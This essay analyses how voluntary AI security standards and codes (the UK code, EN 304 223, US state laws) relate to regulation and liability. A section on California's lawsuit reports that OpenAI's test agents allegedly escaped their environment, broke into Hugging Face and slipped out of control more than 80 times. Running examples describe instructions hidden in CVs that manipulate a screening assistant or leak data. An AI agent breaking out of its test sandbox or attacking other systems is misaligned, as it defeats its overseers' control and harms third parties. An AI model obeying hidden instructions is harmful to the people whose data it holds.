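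Neither figure measures uptake of the code. The first survey took place before the code existed, and in the second, a business could count as having practices just by telling staff not to paste passwords into a chatbot. The second survey's headline findings include awareness of two related British codes, on software security (22% of businesses) and cyber governance (16%), but not of the AI code.

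The surveys also mainly covered businesses that use AI, whereas the code puts most of its duties on developers and system operators. A business may have no security practices for AI and still buy an assistant from a supplier with excellent security. Researchers could measure uptake more usefully by asking suppliers whether they meet every "shall" provision, and then checking some of the answers.

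The checks would matter because some businesses don't know which standards they follow. When DSIT asked businesses whether they followed Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001, 18% did not know, even though the interviewers had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. A five-person firm is unlikely to answer more reliably about 45 separate requirements.

### What Britain has done since

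The government said in 2024 that it would monitor the code's uptake and effectiveness. techUK asked for more detail on how it would do this and decide whether to regulate. In its January 2025 response, the government did not say what level of uptake would count as failure or when it would decide. *UK's new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a note on the final code by the law firm RPC, still described regulation as something the government would consider after monitoring.

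Other parts of the plan have progressed. ETSI adopted its standard, and the UK government promised in *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy* to update the code to match it. Officials also commissioned DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, a study of the companies that sell these services. It can show that help is available, but not how many firms follow the code.

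In UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* (2025), a ministerial statement, the government repeated a commitment to legislate to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Such a law might cover the laboratory in the example, but it would not cover the software firm. It also might not deal with security, because the statement describes it as building on laboratories' earlier commitments to develop and deploy their systems responsibly.

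### The precedent of connected devices

Britain has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In October 2018, the government published a code for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, speakers and toys. ETSI developed it into a European standard, EN 303 645, and compulsory rules took effect in Britain in April 2024. The AI code has also become a European standard, but no compulsory rules based on it have taken effect in Britain.

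The law made only the first three of the code's 13 guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers may not give all their devices the same default password, and they must tell people how to report security flaws and how long they will provide security updates.

techUK attributes the change from code to law to a lack of adherence. It is easy to see why many manufacturers did not follow the code. A shopper comparing two cheap cameras can see the price and the picture quality but not how the camera handles passwords. The owner may not suffer from a weak password either, because a hijacked camera can go on working normally while attackers use it against somebody else's website. Manufacturers that spent money on security therefore had higher costs and little to show for them.

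AI has both of these problems. An employer can't see whether the assistant resists hidden instructions, and often someone else suffers if it fails. But AI suppliers differ from camera makers in two ways that could help a voluntary code. Many of their customers are businesses, which can ask questions and insist on terms that a shopper couldn't. And a laboratory that improves a hosted model protects all its customers at once, whereas a camera maker may depend on owners to install an update.

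A voluntary code is also more likely to work when it covers few firms. The UK government says all the major app store operators are implementing its voluntary code on app security and privacy. There are few enough of them for officials to speak to each one. The same approach could work for the leading AI laboratories, but not for the thousands of software firms that build products on their models. Yet the government has promised a law for the laboratories and left the software firms with a voluntary code. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent the gravest harms, but it relies on voluntary compliance where that is least likely to work.

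Picking three rules for AI is also harder. An inspector can check for a shared default password by opening a few boxes, but prompt injection has no equally simple remedy. Some duties in the AI code would be just as easy to check, such as publishing a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which an inspector could look for on the supplier's website. The AI code has no equivalent of the rule on update periods, but a natural one would require suppliers of hosted models to state how long they will keep each version available. That would have spared the software firm the risk of losing its model halfway through a hiring round.

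A law of this kind would not stop a candidate from manipulating a ranking. The device law did not make cameras secure in every respect either, but it removed some of the worst practices at little cost and without requiring legislators to predict new attacks.

Waiting for a voluntary code to fail before regulating takes years. techUK estimated that devices took about eight years to go from a voluntary code to regulation. The device rules started only five and a half years after the 2018 code, so techUK probably counted from earlier work. If the AI code also took five and a half years, compulsory rules would start in mid-2030.

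### Filing in China

China has made a nominally voluntary standard hard to avoid by connecting it to official approval. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and the "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But under Chinese rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard sets out what that assessment should cover.

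A company could show in another way that its service is secure, but it would have to delay its launch while it persuaded an official to accept an unfamiliar method, so most companies will presumably follow the standard. By contrast, a European firm that ignores a harmonised standard can usually still put its product on the market and defend its choice later.

The Chinese standard also covers much more than attacks. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and many of its requirements concern what a service may generate, including political content. A company that meets them has not necessarily protected its model weights against theft. The filing rules are aimed at services for the public, so a CV-screening assistant that employers use internally would probably fall outside them.

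### American laws on disclosure and audits

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but none of them prescribes a security standard.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks and to comply with it. They must describe how they protect unreleased model weights and how they take national and international standards into account, but they need not adopt any particular standard. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

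New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

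Suppose one laboratory writes in its framework that it will protect its weights against the kinds of attackers in RAND's third security level, including a bribed engineer. Another writes only that it restricts access to its weights. In California, the first laboratory breaks the law if its protections fall short of what it wrote, while the second can comply with ordinary security. Laboratories therefore have a reason to promise little, in vague terms.

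Disclosure could plausibly work for a few famous companies, because customers, journalists and competitors would read their frameworks and notice which laboratory promised less. It would work less well for thousands of small suppliers, whose frameworks hardly anyone would read.

Audits make it harder for a laboratory to publish good rules and ignore them, but an auditor can only check the laboratory against given criteria. If the laboratory's framework only requires it to restrict access to model weights, an auditor may confirm that some restriction exists without finding out whether it would stop a thief.

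New York's law will not apply to the software firm because of the revenue threshold. The firm could still benefit, because the laboratory's framework may contain information the laboratory would never have given such a small customer.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has used voluntary commitments with deadlines. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

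The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors can use that month to learn how each company works, but they won't yet know what they have to check. If the standards are specific about matters such as access to weights, the accord could come closer to a security standard than any of the three state laws. If they only require each company to have a committee and a written policy, the audits will reveal little about security.

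A company that misses one of the accord's deadlines does not break the law. The government can still pressure the six named companies, especially those that want federal contracts. But that pressure depends on the administration staying interested, whereas a statute stays in force until legislators repeal it.

| Measure | What firms have to do | Is a security standard binding? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI code | Nothing by law | No |
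| British law on connected devices | Meet three security requirements | Partly: the law took three guidelines from the code |
| Chinese filing rules | Assess and file certain public services | Not formally, but hard to avoid |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | No, each developer chooses its own measures |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents | No |
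| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | No, though auditors will check developers |
| White House accord | Nothing by law; six companies agreed to hire auditors | Not yet; minimum standards are due in January |

### Deciding in advance when to legislate

The British government could make its promise to monitor the code more credible by deciding in advance what result would lead to a law. For example, it could announce that it will legislate if fewer than half of the firms that sell AI systems to public bodies meet every "shall" provision by the end of 2028. Public bodies could ask suppliers which provisions they meet when buying from them, and an assessor could check a random sample of the answers. Some respondents to the consultation had already suggested using government purchasing to promote the code.

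Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and firms might interpret the looser provisions, such as the one on "proportionate protections", in their own favour. The government could reduce the second problem by counting only provisions that an outsider can check, such as those on publishing a vulnerability policy or keeping an inventory of models. This would measure only part of the code, but firms that neglect these easier provisions are unlikely to be following the harder ones.

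Choosing a threshold would also help firms that already follow the code. The software firm can spend money on conformity without knowing whether its competitors will have to do the same. If it knew that poor uptake would lead to a law, it could treat that spending as early preparation for a likely legal duty.

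## Standards as evidence in court

Suppose an attacker uses the CV-screening assistant to steal the employer's applicant database, and the software firm never tested the assistant before release. EN 304 223 requires such a test, but the firm never claimed to follow it. A court can't hold the firm liable just for ignoring a voluntary standard, but it can use the standard to decide whether the firm breached a legal duty.

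In a negligence case, the standard helps the court decide how much care a reasonable firm would have taken. In a product liability case, it helps show how safe the assistant should have been, however careful the firm was. In a false-statement case, the standard matters because the firm claimed to follow it. If the firm had advertised the assistant as conforming to EN 304 223, the missing test would have made the advertisement false even if nobody had attacked the assistant.

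Claimants can combine these arguments. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

### Reasonable care

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. A standard mostly helps to show whether the defendant took reasonable care. The requirement to test before release, for example, is evidence that experts knew of the risk and thought the precaution practical. The defendant can reply that it did something else that worked just as well.

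In many American states, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. Departing from a voluntary standard is only evidence of negligence, which a jury can weigh against everything else in the case.

Following a standard is also only evidence of reasonable care. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

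Hand later put the idea into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost an employer $10,000 a year to have someone review the assistant's logs, and that without a review there is a 2% chance each year of an unnoticed leak that does $2 million of damage. The expected loss is $40,000, so not reviewing the logs would be negligent. Under EN 304 223, analysing logs is only a recommendation, so the same employer could conform to the standard and be negligent. If the chance of a leak were 0.2%, the expected loss would be $4,000 and the employer could reasonably skip the review. Courts seldom have figures this neat, and many never use the formula, but it shows why the verb in a standard can't settle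 the matter.

Treating conformity with a standard as a full defence would make the law more predictable, especially for small firms. Without that defence, a firm might fairly object that it followed the best published advice and could not have known that a jury would later want more. But ETSI itself calls its standard a baseline, and companies help to write the standards that courts later use to judge them. With a full defence, those companies could limit their own liability by keeping the requirements low.

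### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by that date. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Software now expressly counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The hosted version of the assistant is therefore covered, although it probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The laboratory can also be liable if its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective. The volunteers are exempt if they supply their document reader outside any commercial activity, but the software firm is still liable if the reader makes its assistant defective.

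A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other circumstances, relevant product safety requirements, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A court could use EN 304 223 as evidence of the safety people are entitled to expect. A firm can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the defect.

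The Directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, and that the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Breaking a purely voluntary standard does not raise the presumption, because no law lays down its requirements. This limit is justified because a legislature that makes a requirement mandatory has decided that every product needs it, while a standards committee has only decided what firms must do to claim conformity. If departing from any published standard raised the presumption, voluntary standards would become nearly compulsory without a legislature having voted on them.

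If the Commission cites prEN 18282 as a harmonised standard, the claimant could use it to explain what Article 15 of the AI Act requires, but would still have to show that the assistant breaches Article 15 itself. Neither Article 15 nor the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to the assistant until December 2027. For almost a year before that, claimants will be able to use the Directive against new software but will have trouble finding a mandatory AI security requirement that the software breaches.

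Claimants may find another presumption easier to use. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm doesn't. A firm that kept the audit trail EN 304 223 requires would at least have evidence to disclose, though some of it might help the claimant.

The Directive's main limitation is that it covers few types of loss. It compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so companies can't claim for their own losses.

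| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An applicant misses an interview because somebody else manipulated the ranking | No, this is a purely economic loss |
| An applicant develops a medically recognised depression because of a defect | Yes, if they can prove the link |
| An applicant's home address leaks | No, a leak is an infringement of privacy |
| A hijacked assistant sends an applicant a malicious file that deletes their family photographs | Yes, unless they can restore the photographs at no cost |
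| The employer's applicant database is wiped | No, the employer is a company and used the data professionally |

The Directive therefore does little about the most likely results of an attack on the assistant. It would matter much more for AI that controls a car, a boiler or an insulin pump, because a successful attack there can injure someone.

### False claims to government buyers

A firm that falsely says it follows a standard can be liable for that statement, in addition to any liability for falling short of the standard. Ordinary customers usually sue for breach of contract, misrepresentation or deceptive advertising. The US government has a stronger remedy in the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" doesn't cover honest mistakes, but it does cover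 reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its statements are true.

In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case involving its self-assessed implementation of NIST SP 800-171. It had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. The Pentagon now relies on the same kind of self-assessment while it reconsiders its certification scheme, so the threat of such a case is one of the main reasons for contractors to report their scores honestly.

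The genetics company Illumina paid $9.8 million in the same year to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies sequencing machines with insecure software. The government alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed the software followed ISO and NIST standards. It argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

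Whistleblowers can start these cases and usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money. This gives an engineer who knows that nobody ran the security tests a reason to say so, which certificates and questionnaires don't provide. Suppliers, like laboratories under California's disclosure law, may respond by promising little, so a buyer has to write the standard into the contract.

### States that reward a recognised framework

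Some American states go further than treating a standard as evidence. Under an Ohio law from 2018, a business sued over a data breach can defeat a claim that its security was careless by proving, as an affirmative defence, that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Utah and Iowa have similar laws. Connecticut's law protects businesses only against punitive damages, and Texas's law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

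Ohio's list of frameworks includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its SP 800-53 catalogue and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, but not EN 304 223. A software firm could follow every provision of that European standard and still have to show that its programme matched a listed framework. ISO/IEC 27090 has a number from the 27000 family, but it is guidance on AI threats and would hardly amount to a whole security programme.

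The Ohio law also covers only tort claims over data breaches, so it doesn't apply to a manipulated ranking or to a customer's suit for breach of contract. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 includes a defence specific to AI. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't affect private lawsuits.

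These laws are a reasonable compromise for small businesses, which get a clear target and some protection for reaching it. They are harder to justify when the framework barely covers the type of attack that occurred. An employer could have an excellent programme for passwords and backups, lose its applicant database through an instruction hidden in a CV, and still have a defence if the applicants sued.

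### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI itself announced the incident. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to break into another company's servers. It also reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

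California sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. They appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which describes several missing safeguards:

- OpenAI builds protections into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training.
- The testing environment was flawed, and OpenAI used it for models it knew to be dangerous.
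- OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left that environment.
- OpenAI's monitoring was so weak that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's introduction compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own words and names no outside security standard. The state says that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then failed to follow its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies one of these policies as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring. A company's own policy can therefore serve the same purpose in court as a standard it claims to follow.

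California doesn't need a standard to use the laws it relies on against OpenAI. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law covers dangers to the public. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that these prohibitions are not new, even if OpenAI's technology is.

EN 304 223 would have given California mixed support. It requires developers to build models in separate environments, which is relevant to the alleged flaws in the testing environment. But it only recommends analysing logs, so OpenAI could have missed the warning signs and still conformed. ETSI also wrote the standard to protect AI systems from attack, but in this case an AI system carried out the attack.

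OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

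The first part of this reply has some support. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and alleges that none of them can reliably control its systems. Four nonprofits filed it four days before California sued. But the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could also say that his competitors had no radios, and he was still held liable. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't bind a court applying the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge may well find the reasoning persuasive.

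OpenAI has a better answer to the allegation about removed protections. A laboratory can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack, so some tests need a model without its usual safeguards. That makes the test environment and the monitoring more important, and the state's case is probably strongest on those two points.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each of the two named defendants for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

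80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly affect OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. The order to change its practices could still matter more than the money, because a judge who orders adequate monitoring has to specify what that means. A published standard would be an obvious place to look, and OpenAI would then have to follow whatever the judge took from it.

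### The rejected applicant

Suppose a candidate hides an instruction in their CV and takes the last of ten interview places. The applicant in eleventh place finds out and wants compensation.

The new Directive doesn't cover the loss. To win in negligence, the applicant would have to persuade a court that the employer or the software firm owed them a duty to protect their chance of a job, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely economic loss to people who have no contract with the defendant. Causation would also be difficult to prove. If all ten people on the shortlist had an equal chance, the applicant lost a 10% chance of the job because of the attack, but many courts require proof that the applicant would more likely than not have been hired. Proving that the firm ignored EN 304 223 wouldn't help with either problem.

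The applicant would have a stronger claim if the assistant had also scored them lower because of their age. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against the supplier of screening software, not just the employers. But that claim would concern bias, and a security standard would be of little use as evidence.

Otherwise, the applicant may get only an explanation. If the rejection was fully automated, EU data protection law generally lets them ask for a person to review it. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require businesses to explain adverse hiring decisions made with automated tools and to offer an appeal, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models*, though enforcement is on hold while a lawsuit continues.

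### The employer whose data leaked

The applicants whose details leaked in the opening example may blame the employer, though it was also a victim of the theft. In the EU, they can claim compensation from it under data protection law, even for distress. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen data (C-340/21). The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation that controls the data has to prove that its security was appropriate, and a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation.

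In such a case, the employer's defence depends on its records. If it tested the assistant before deployment, limited its permissions and reviewed the logs, it can cite EN 304 223 to show that others regard these as sensible precautions. An employer that relied only on the software firm's certificate has much less evidence that it took care.

American applicants might sue for negligence. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that stores employees' sensitive data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it, and allowed the employees to claim for purely economic losses. Applicants could argue that they are in the same position. They might also claim an implied contract, as a user did after a leak at Mixpanel, which handled data about OpenAI's users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach*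 (2025) reports that the user sued both companies, so a company may have to defend itself even when the leak began at its supplier. In Ohio, the employer could try to rely on the state's affirmative defence.

The employer will then want its money back, but it can't use the new Directive. In many American states, it also can't recover purely economic losses in negligence from a firm with which it has a contract. So its best claim against the software firm is usually for breach of contract, and EN 304 223 matters most if the firm promised in that contract to follow it. The employer has no contract with the laboratory, and the volunteers' licence almost certainly disclaims all liability. If the applicants win €300,000 and the software firm's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of €20,000, the employer will probably have to pay the other €280,000 itself, unless it is insured.
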